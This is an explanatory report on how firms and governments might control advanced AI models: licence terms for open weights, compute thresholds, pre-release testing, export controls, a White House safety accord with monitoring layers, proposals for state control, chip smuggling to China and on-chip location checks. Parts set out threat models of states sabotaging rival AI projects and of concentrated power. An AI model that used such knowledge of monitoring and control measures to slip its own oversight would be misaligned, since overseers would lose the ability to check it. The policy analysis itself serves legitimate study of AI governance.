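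Film studios encrypted their DVDs and gave the keys only to manufacturers who signed a licence. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, and two people he knew online released DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption. The body that licensed the keys sued people who had posted the program, including Andrew Bunner, who had never signed a licence, under trade secret law. In 2004 a California appeals court rejected a preliminary ban on posting the program because DeCSS had spread so widely that the encryption method was probably no longer secret.

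The studios did better with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law that forbids tools for breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. In 2009 a judge used it to stop the software company RealNetworks from selling a program that copied DVDs to a hard drive. An AI developer would struggle to use the same law. Copyright might not protect weights, and as Henderson and Lemley point out, nobody has to break a lock to get weights that the developer has published.

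Record labels in the United States opened legal proceedings against about 35,000 individuals between 2003 and 2008, then largely gave up on mass lawsuits. They had found these people through public file-sharing networks, where investigators could see the internet addresses of those sharing songs. Someone who only listened to copied songs at home was practically impossible to detect. Apple removed copy protection from the music in its online store in 2009.

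These measures kept copying tools out of ordinary shops and made copying inconvenient enough that many people paid instead. They failed to stop copying because once one person broke the protection, everyone else could copy the unprotected file, and no lawsuit could remove it from every computer. A developer that publishes its model's weights is in this position from the start, because it has released the unprotected file itself.

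### Is it enough to bind the large firms?

A licence may work without binding every user. The weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes and need expensive hardware to run, so most people will rent K3 from a hosting company. These companies have known addresses, money to lose and other business to protect. Seven of them were already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, when Willison wrote about the release. If Moonshot can bind the hosts, it has some say over millions of people whom it could never sue individually.

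This shows signs of working commercially. According to Huxiu, Moonshot has negotiated with companies including Microsoft and DigitalOcean for up to 30% of revenue. Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models already exceeds it. But some specialised hosts fall below it. SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of access to models, earned about $7.7 million in 2025. Huxiu found no significant confirmed income from the new terms so far and thinks their main effect is to get large hosts to negotiate.

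A licence can influence a cloud company even if it is unclear whether courts would enforce it. The company probably doesn't want to be the test case on whether copyright covers model weights, and it may want good relations with Moonshot when the next model comes out. This influence is limited, though, because the company can instead host DeepSeek V4-Pro under the MIT licence without owing anyone anything.

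The objection to relying on licence terms is that the most dangerous users are the least likely to obey them. A possible claim for breach of contract won't deter extortionists who already risk prison. Moonshot wrote K3's licence to earn money from hosts rather than to prevent misuse. Extortionists using K3 might hardly be in breach, because the licence lists no forbidden uses beyond requiring users to follow the law, and it exempts internal use from its two commercial conditions.

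Which side is right depends on whether the concern is companies running millions of copies or one person misusing a single copy. A licence gives the developer some influence, though weak, over how many copies large companies run and who profits from them, but almost none over someone who wants to use a copy to build a weapon.

Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislators should ban harmful uses directly instead of relying on companies' terms. California has combined the two approaches for AI-generated content. Its AI Transparency Act requires developers to make licensees preserve the system's ability to mark its output as AI-made. A developer that learns that a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The duty to stop comes from the statute, so it should hold even if no one owns the weights.

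## Government permits, release rules and power over firms

A statute applies to people whether or not they agreed to it, so a government can act against people whom a licence doesn't bind. It can forbid a company to train a model, delay a release, stop the weights from leaving the country, refuse to buy from a company it distrusts, or take the company over. How well this works depends mostly on whether the developer, or whoever holds the weights, is somewhere the government can inspect or fine them.

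### Laws that start at a compute threshold

A model can't be tested before it exists, so lawmakers who want to act that early usually look at training compute, which a developer has to plan in advance and which roughly predicts how capable the model will be.

The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify models that pose "systemic risks", according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The developer can also argue that the model is harmless despite its size. The Commission can impose large fines and, in serious cases, make the developer withdraw the model from the European market. However, the developer doesn't need a permit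 to start training.

California nearly adopted a stricter law. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down. Open-weight developers objected that they could not shut down copies on other people's computers, and the legislature narrowed the duty to copies under the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He argued that it singled out large models regardless of how people used them, and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

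A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which keeps the 10^26 threshold but mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Even this law may not last, because in December 2025 President Trump signed an order against what the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI innovation and security calls a costly compliance regime of varying state laws. The order can't repeal a state's law, but the federal government can challenge one in court.

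China has something closer to a permit. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. The rule applies to services for people in mainland China, so it has not stopped DeepSeek or Moonshot from publishing model weights for people elsewhere.

A fixed threshold also covers more models over time, and an agency that can examine ten models carefully would have trouble with two hundred. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the first model above 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025. Extrapolating from earlier trends, it projected about 30 notable models above that line by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Its more cautious scenario gives 61 by 2030, and its most aggressive one gives 528.

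A government that wants to keep human-level systems under control can't rely on a compute threshold for long, whether it raises the threshold or leaves it fixed. In Epoch AI's middle scenario, the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold each year, so a threshold of 10^26 operations in early 2025 would have to rise to about 2 × 10^27 two years later to keep pace. But raising it would exempt new systems as capable as those it once covered. If the threshold stays fixed, better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, and eventually with less than the threshold.

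### Testing before release

A government can instead test what a model can do once it is finished. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that encourages but does not require developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before a release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts set 90 days.

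Testing avoids relying on compute, which is a poor measure of ability, but a missed flaw is far more serious in an open-weight model than in a closed one. If officials miss a flaw in a closed model, its developer can still fix it or switch the model off. A test before publication is the government's only chance to stop an open-weight model from spreading, and 30 days is not much time to discover everything that users might later train it to do.

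### Export control of a file

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that placed export controls on model weights. A company would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule also covered some models that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology. Companies based in the United States and eighteen allied countries would have been largely exempt.

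The rule exempted published weights. American export law generally doesn't cover information that anyone can get, and officials judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks at the time. Oddly, an American company would therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to a single laboratory in Brazil, but not to post them online.

Closed models that were weaker than the best open-weight model were also exempt. This was sensible, since there is little point in guarding a model when foreigners can download a better one. It also meant that the government was trying to control only the lead of closed models over open ones. Whenever somebody released a stronger open-weight model, more closed models would have become exempt.

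The rule was never really tested. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule, which it considered a burden on American innovation. Nothing has replaced it as a general control on weights, but the government can still act against a single company, as it did in June 2026 when its order made Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5.

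### Chinese models in American companies

Export controls keep a country's own models from going abroad, but by 2026 officials in Washington were at least as worried about Chinese open-weight models coming in. The three most popular models on OpenRouter in October were all Chinese. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and DoorDash, a delivery company, sends some internal tasks to Moonshot's Kimi. American companies like these models because they are cheap and good enough, but critics of China in Washington fear that the companies will come to depend on them.

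In July the Trump administration was considering whether to block American access to Chinese models on security grounds. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models* (2026) noted that this could benefit OpenAI and Anthropic. That month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also raised the possibility of sanctioning Chinese companies found guilty of stealing intellectual property through distillation.

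By late November the government had done neither. Three people told Reuters that officials were discussing a much weaker measure, which would require American companies to say on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Reuters report, published by AsiaOne as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), describes this as an attempt to discourage use without angering industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed it. He and a colleague had already opened an investigation and written to Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor.

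This caution may be partly because the usual tools work poorly on models that people can download. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on its blacklist, the Entity List, in January 2025. American companies now need a licence to sell Zhipu technology, but the listing doesn't stop them from using its models. The department can also ban foreign technology that it considers a security risk, as it did in 2024 with the antivirus program of Kaspersky, a Russian company. That ban was effective because an antivirus program is of little use without constant updates from its maker, whereas a downloaded copy of Qwen keeps working without anything from Alibaba.

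A ban on Chinese models would therefore have to target the Americans who use them. It could probably stop Airbnb and the large hosting companies, which have lawyers and care about their reputations. It would have little effect on a programmer who already has the weights at home, and none on users in other countries.

The government could at least stop using such models itself, because a procurement ban doesn't require anyone else's cooperation. Trump signed a different procurement ban in July 2025, against AI models with "ideological biases". But control over even the government's own use of models has been loose. In September 2026 Reuters reported that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, although the FBI had accused the model's developer of copying Anthropic's technology.

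### The White House accord

The American government has so far preferred to ask its leading companies for promises. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Companies are to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team confirm that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the other three layers.

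The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the accord's first deadlines on December 3. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then, according to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

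Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Saunders (2026) reports in *AIPolitics 29* that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had taken the same position on television two weeks before it was signed. A company that misses a deadline breaks no law, though it may embarrass itself and annoy the president, which matters to a business that depends on government contracts and goodwill.

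The accord's four layers cover how a company monitors its own models. None of them limits whom the company may sell to or whether it may publish weights, so the accord has less effect on who can have a human-level system than its name suggests. Meta and Nvidia, which both publish some of their weights, could sign it and continue to do so.

### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks promises are not enough. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out five principles for a law on frontier models. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would test each model, and evaluators working inside the companies would have nearly the same access as employees. The other two principles would keep AI from improving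 itself without human involvement and moderate the pace of the whole industry.

Two parts would change the balance of power between the state and the companies. The government could block a release, or even training and internal use, if it found the risk unacceptable. In effect, companies would need a permit. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that Amodei wants a defined administrative process to keep such decisions from being secretive or arbitrary. Companies would also have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. The wait would be 60 to 90 days in the version that AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) describes. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait.

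Amodei wants a law because he thinks voluntary restraint fails if "the defection of one company" puts everybody at risk. David Sacks, a White House adviser, calls the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. This can happen even when companies act in good faith. Tests, audits and resident evaluators cost a large company a small share of its revenue, but they might keep a new competitor from ever starting. A limit on the pace of progress also tends to preserve the ranking of companies at the time it starts. Karpf (2026), who favours regulation, similarly argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* against letting Amodei design it, since Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

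The suspicion that the plan serves Anthropic is reasonable, but it doesn't make the plan wrong. The power to block training would restrict most the developers closest to the frontier, which for now include Anthropic. The measures that most clearly serve the company are those aimed at outsiders, namely the chip controls, ban on renting data centres to China and crackdown on distillation that Amodei would combine with the law. A draft law would make the charge easier to judge, especially by showing whether small developers and open-weight models had to meet the same requirements as Anthropic.

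Such a law may not pass soon. Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia, told Stanton that the administration would veto anything they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy at the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might cooperate after seeing the results of inaction.

### When a company refuses the government

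The American government can act more harshly against a company that angers it than the mild accord suggests. Early in 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The department threatened to label Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain, which would keep defence contractors from using Claude in their military work. It also threatened to force the company to cooperate under the Defense Production Act of 1950. The threats seemed inconsistent, because the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable.

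Anthropic did not give in, and on February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

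The government could not make Anthropic change its terms, at least not quickly, but Anthropic could not stop the military from getting a similar service elsewhere. By May the department had agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security. Like any customer, a government gains power over each company when several sell nearly the same thing.

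Forcing a company to comply is legally harder. The Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones, but no court has decided whether the president could use it to make a developer retrain a model without its safeguards. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had needed authority from Congress to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Congress can give such authority. In 1946, it made the federal government the owner of nearly all the nation's fissile material and the plants that produced it.

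### The case for taking control

Some people think governments will end up controlling human-level AI, and perhaps should. Herd (2025) argues in *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* that states exist largely to protect their security, and that they will want to control human-level AI once they see it as a source of military power. They could do so without nationalising anything. Officials could begin by visiting the leading laboratories and asking to be kept informed, with an implied threat of legal trouble, and take formal control only when the technology seemed close.

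Herd's main argument for this is that if fewer organisations have such systems, there are fewer chances for someone to release one recklessly or use one for an attack. Governments also tend to be more patient than companies. In the three precedents Herd offers, states slowed the spread of nuclear weapons dramatically and of missile technology moderately, but failed to contain encryption.

Events since then support only part of the prediction. Thirty days of early access and the June order against Anthropic look much like the gradual involvement that Herd described. Yet the same administration withdrew the rule on weights and told companies to police themselves, even though OpenAI's president was already saying that AGI had probably arrived. Herd admits to having no expertise in law or government and got the list of laws that might justify a takeover from two chatbots, so the list is weak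 evidence that the courts would agree.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) offers a more developed plan. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They compare advanced AI to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and want states to keep its most dangerous abilities from terrorists and small hostile states. Governments would track AI chips as they track enriched uranium, help companies protect their model weights, and make sure companies screen the users of public systems. An international agreement would ban publishing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist's skill.

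Hendrycks and colleagues' plan prioritizes keeping model weights from terrorists over keeping them from China. They don't think American companies can protect their weights from China, and trying would take years and drive away the Chinese researchers who make up more than a tenth of the research staff at most of these companies. They consider theft by a rival superpower less dangerous than publication, because a superpower has much to lose from a plague, while terrorists, who could also use published weights, may not.

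They also reject licensing, arguing that good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They would have the government test safeguards, partly because much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is classified. They would also presume developers partly liable if someone uses their systems to cause a catastrophe. Liability suits a company with assets and a closed model it can keep improving. It works less well for open weights, because developers can't improve copies they no longer control, and foreign developers may never pay.

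Hendrycks and colleagues would ban publishing AI models with the skills of an expert virologist. Like most limits set at a fixed level of ability, this ban would become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. In the first year only a few companies might be able to train such a model, and two governments could perhaps restrain them all. Later, more and more companies and countries would have to comply, and the ban would fail as soon as one of them published a model. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that nonproliferation isn't permanent. They want it to provide time to stockpile protective equipment and strengthen infrastructure, which is a more modest and more believable aim than permanent control.

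### Concentrated power and rival states

Controls that keep a human-level system from terrorists also keep it from everyone except whoever runs the government. Rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, leak information or work slowly. A government with millions of obedient artificial workers would need far fewer people. The dispute over surveillance shows that this matters even before AI takes over whole professions. A state can collect more messages than its analysts could ever read, and the shortage of analysts has protected people who had no legal protection. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that AI surveillance might support an "unshakable totalitarian regime".

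Leaving the systems with companies isn't obviously safer, since nobody elected Anthropic. People were protected in the February dispute because power was divided. A company could refuse, a court could hear its case, and newspapers could report on both. A government takeover would remove the company's ability to refuse and, if the government classified the work, make it harder for courts to hear cases and newspapers to report on them.

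Government control may also make rivalry between states worse. Herd worries that a race between companies would become a race between governments with a history of distrust, and that those governments would cut corners on safety. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state that sees a rival close to overwhelming AI power to respond with sabotage. In their account, it would start with spying, then secretly spoil training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres, and finally bomb the data centres or their power stations. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction and think the threat could keep the peace, as nuclear deterrence did.

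Whether states could stop each other's dangerous AI projects depends on each side knowing how far the other has got. Satellites can detect a missile silo but not an improvement in an algorithm, so a state might guess wrong and either attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. This uncertainty is also a reason not to build a secret government laboratory, which would alarm rivals much more than a company that sells its model to the public.

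### Free speech as a limit

American free-speech law is especially strict about rules that block publication in advance. In 1979 a judge did block the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information. Near the end of the dispute over encryption, a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

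It is harder to argue that model weights are speech, because no person writes them and nobody can read them. The same facts weaken a developer's copyright in them. No court has settled whether weights are speech. A ban on publishing models that demonstrably help people make weapons would probably survive a challenge more easily than a ban on publishing all models above a compute threshold, since the government could point to a specific danger.

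A ban on Chinese models would raise the question of whether Americans have a First Amendment right to receive them. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office for communist propaganda from abroad before they could receive it. But in January 2025 it upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. The court's main reason was the data TikTok collected on Americans. That reasoning would not carry over easily to a Chinese model such as Qwen, because a company can run a copy on its own servers without sending any data to China.

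### Developers abroad

Most of these tools work only on companies within the state's jurisdiction. Some governments have also gained power over foreign developers, usually by controlling something those developers want.

| Tool | Reaches foreign developers? | Works on copies already downloaded? |
|---|---|---|
| Permits and compute thresholds | Only if they want to sell in the country, as with the EU's AI Act | No |
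| Mandatory testing | Only if they want to sell in the country | No |
| Export control of weights | Partly, if they depend on the country's chips or technology | No |
| Procurement ban | Costs them one customer | Only in government offices |
| Blacklist or sanctions | Yes, if they need the country's suppliers or banks | No |
| Ban on using foreign models | Costs them customers in that country | Only where the state can find the user |
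| Direction or takeover of a company | No | No |

A company that earns a large share of its revenue in Europe will probably comply with the AI Act even if it trains its models in California. But it can withdraw, as Meta did when it denied European companies a licence for Llama 4. A developer that gives its weights away has less to lose, because it has few European sales for the Commission to threaten.

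An agreement between governments would reach further than any of these tools, because each state could use its full powers over its own companies. Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls while coordinating with China on safety. The two countries took a small step in September 2026 by agreeing on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline does not commit Beijing to stopping DeepSeek or Alibaba from publishing their next models, and China has little reason to make that commitment while open weights win Chinese companies customers in the United States.

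## Controlling the chips

Chinese developers have few European sales to lose and are not bound by an American licence, but they want American-designed chips. A government that controls the supply of chips can therefore put pressure on companies it cannot fine. Chips are also easier to count and withhold than algorithms or weights, and very few companies can make the best ones.

### From lithography machine to data centre

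Nvidia designs the B300, one of its main AI chips, but other companies make it. Manufacturing requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML supplies. Each machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin to produce light, which mirrors direct onto a silicon wafer to print patterns too fine for ordinary light. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China.

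TSMC, a Taiwanese company, uses them to make about 90% of the world's most advanced processors, mostly in Taiwan. Each AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Nearly all of this memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory into one unit. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that chipmaking, packaging and memory have all struggled to keep up with demand.

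Companies such as Dell and Supermicro build the finished chips into servers and sell them to data centres. Five technology companies spent more than $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and the International Energy Agency expected them to spend 75% more in 2026. According to customs records in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

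The United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could therefore stop most production if they acted together. The US government also claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, so its rules apply to TSMC as well as Nvidia. Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold, because so few factories make them and new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

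A government that started late but registered every new chip would still cover more than half of the world's AI computing power within about a year, if sales kept growing at their recent rate. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, each year's chips add more computing power than those of all earlier years combined. The unregistered chips could still be enough for a large training run.

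### What the export rules allow

In October 2022, the United States limited the performance of chips that could be exported to China. Nvidia designed weaker models to stay within the limits, and the Commerce Department tightened them a year later. Nvidia then sold China the H20, another weaker chip, until April 2025, when the department began to require a licence for that too. By then China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s. Washington allowed sales again in July, but Beijing restricted the imports.

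In December 2025 President Trump went further and allowed sales of the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. A rule the following month let officials decide on applications case by case. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had reached mainland China under these licences by November 2026.

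### How many chips were smuggled

A smuggling operation usually begins with an ordinary purchase. A little-known company in Southeast Asia orders servers, supposedly for its own data centre, and passes them to brokers who ship them to China. The brokers can advertise fairly openly there because Chinese law doesn't forbid selling chips that the United States has restricted. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) lists Chinese universities among the likely buyers.

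The most detailed estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022. A total of 660,000 would be about a third of all the computing power in China.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. First, it added up the allegedly diverted chips in indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted this total for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it on the assumption that investigators had detected about a quarter of the trade, which gave roughly 530,000. Second, it multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the amount each sells, which gave 700,000. The two results agree fairly well, but both depend on guesses. Epoch AI based the detection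 rate partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

Customs records give some independent support to the claim that chips are smuggled to China through Malaysia. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports to China.

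Two cases account for most of the alleged diversions. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. Grunewald notes that these servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of power, yet they reportedly went to a firm in Thailand, where all data centres combined have only a few hundred megawatts. The other case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. In a late 2025 audit, Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them. It later said it had located "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. The missing chips make up almost two fifths of the computing power on Epoch AI's list, so the evidence for large-scale smuggling would be noticeably weaker if Nvidia's later statement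 is right.

### Jensen Huang's testimony

Nvidia called chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket" even after banned chips turned up in the network of a state-owned Chinese company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. But on December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as the first time Huang had publicly acknowledged smuggling into China.

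Huang maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules and never knowingly sold to a smuggler. He said the chips were diverted further down the supply chain, through "our customers' customers' customer" (*Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, The Korea Times, 2026). Servers often sit in boxes for weeks or months before anyone installs them. Nvidia had tried to inspect Megaspeed's boxes, got the impression that the company didn't want to show them all, and stopped selling to it in June 2025. Huang said he had still seen no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The Justice Department is investigating.

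Senators from both parties were sceptical, partly because Huang had concealed a relationship with a Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Huang denied sharing sensitive information. Nvidia profits from every sale, including sales to smugglers it doesn't recognise, so it has a weak incentive to look closely at its buyers. Grunewald observes that in most of the alleged cases, a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had any clear business use for. Nvidia could have noticed this without inspecting any shipments.

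Congress is considering two bipartisan bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require sellers to equip exported chips with a way to check the chips' location.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use a chip without bringing it into China. Megaspeed, for example, rented out servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and others. Until recently, such rentals were generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

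On November 19, 2026, the United States closed much of this route. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the new rule would bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sellers now need a licence to supply chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. Data centres already doing so must get a licence within 90 days. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies, and formally repeals most of the January 2025 rule, including its controls on model weights.

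"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles, and about 760 H100s would reach the limit. Since a frontier training run takes at least 10,000 chips, the limit should cover any serious attempt at one in a single data centre but not small customers. The rule also counts the combined capacity of data centres that work together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by using several buildings.

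Chips are easier to control when they are rented out than when they are sold, because the owner can cut off a customer. The US government has no such power over a chip once it is in a warehouse in Shenzhen. Barnett suggests that governments limit direct sales to small buyers and offer them cloud access instead, which would keep chips in a few large data centres. The November rule is stricter with Chinese customers, some of whom may respond by smuggling more chips.

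### Chips made in China

Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, is well behind its American rivals in both quality and quantity. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. It also cites estimates that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for American companies, wherever TSMC makes their chips. Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI.

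SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, is more optimistic about Chinese production. It estimates that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and could make tens of millions of Huawei processors a year if it used all this capacity for them. The two views may differ partly because they count different things. A processor needs high-bandwidth memory to become a working AI chip, and China is short of that memory.

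Nvidia's supporters argue that an embargo helps Huawei catch up by giving Chinese companies a reason to buy its chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, replies that Beijing will keep up demand for Chinese chips whatever the United States does, and that Huawei can't make enough to meet it. American chips would therefore add to China's computing power and replace few of Huawei's. The institute estimates that without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026.

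The actual lead is smaller, but still large. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two estimates of China's total computing power. One comes from counting chips, and the other, which is partly guesswork, from how much computing power Chinese companies need. Both come to about 2.7 or 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips rented abroad. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the chipmaker Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the chips it makes with Google.

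The controls have probably helped keep China's share small. But they have not stopped DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot from building models close behind the American ones, because a developer can reach a fixed level of ability with far less computing power than it takes to lead. The controls are better at limiting how much AI work China can do than at denying it a particular kind of system.

### Checks built into the chip

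Inspectors wouldn't need to search warehouses if chips could report where they were. To check a chip's location, a trusted server could send it a random number, which the chip would sign with a secret key and send back, and the server would measure how long this took. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes ten milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China.

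A slow answer is less informative, because the chip could be far away or the network busy. The check fails if someone extracts the secret key and uses it to answer from elsewhere. An owner might disconnect the chip, so Barnett proposes that chips stop working unless they regularly prove where they are.

Nvidia has already introduced a less demanding system called Fleet Intelligence, which Huang told the Senate would help detect smuggling, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). When Nvidia first described the service in 2025, customers could choose whether to install it, so a smuggler would not install it.

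Other measures would monitor what chips are doing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed twenty proposed mechanisms and rated how close each was to practical use. The ratings for monitoring show that the readiest methods rely on records and meters outside the chip:

| Measure | What it could show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Which chips a customer rents, and for how long | Usable now | Misses companies that own their chips |
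| Power monitoring | Large, steady use of electricity | Usable now for rough detection | Can't tell AI training from, say, climate simulation |
| Software that classifies workloads | Whether a job is AI training | Usable now with cooperative cloud companies | Nobody has systematically tested it against evasion |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is renting | Near-term | A customer can spread the work over several providers |
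| Metering inside the chip | How many operations it has performed | Needs research and development | No working prototype |

Metering would be the most useful of these to a government that wanted to enforce a compute threshold. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's built-in software. A more secure design would put a second processor in a sealed case between the AI chip and the outside world to check every instruction and data transfer. It would be easier to protect than a system spread across the chip, but a single successful attack would defeat it. Nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

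With a usage permit, a chip would carry an allowance that shrinks as it calculates, and would stop when the allowance ran out unless the owner got a new signed permit. One proposal would scatter 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each able to shut off part of it. They would take up less than 1% of an H100, and an attacker would have to disable a great many of them. However, the chip's owner would have physical access to all of them.

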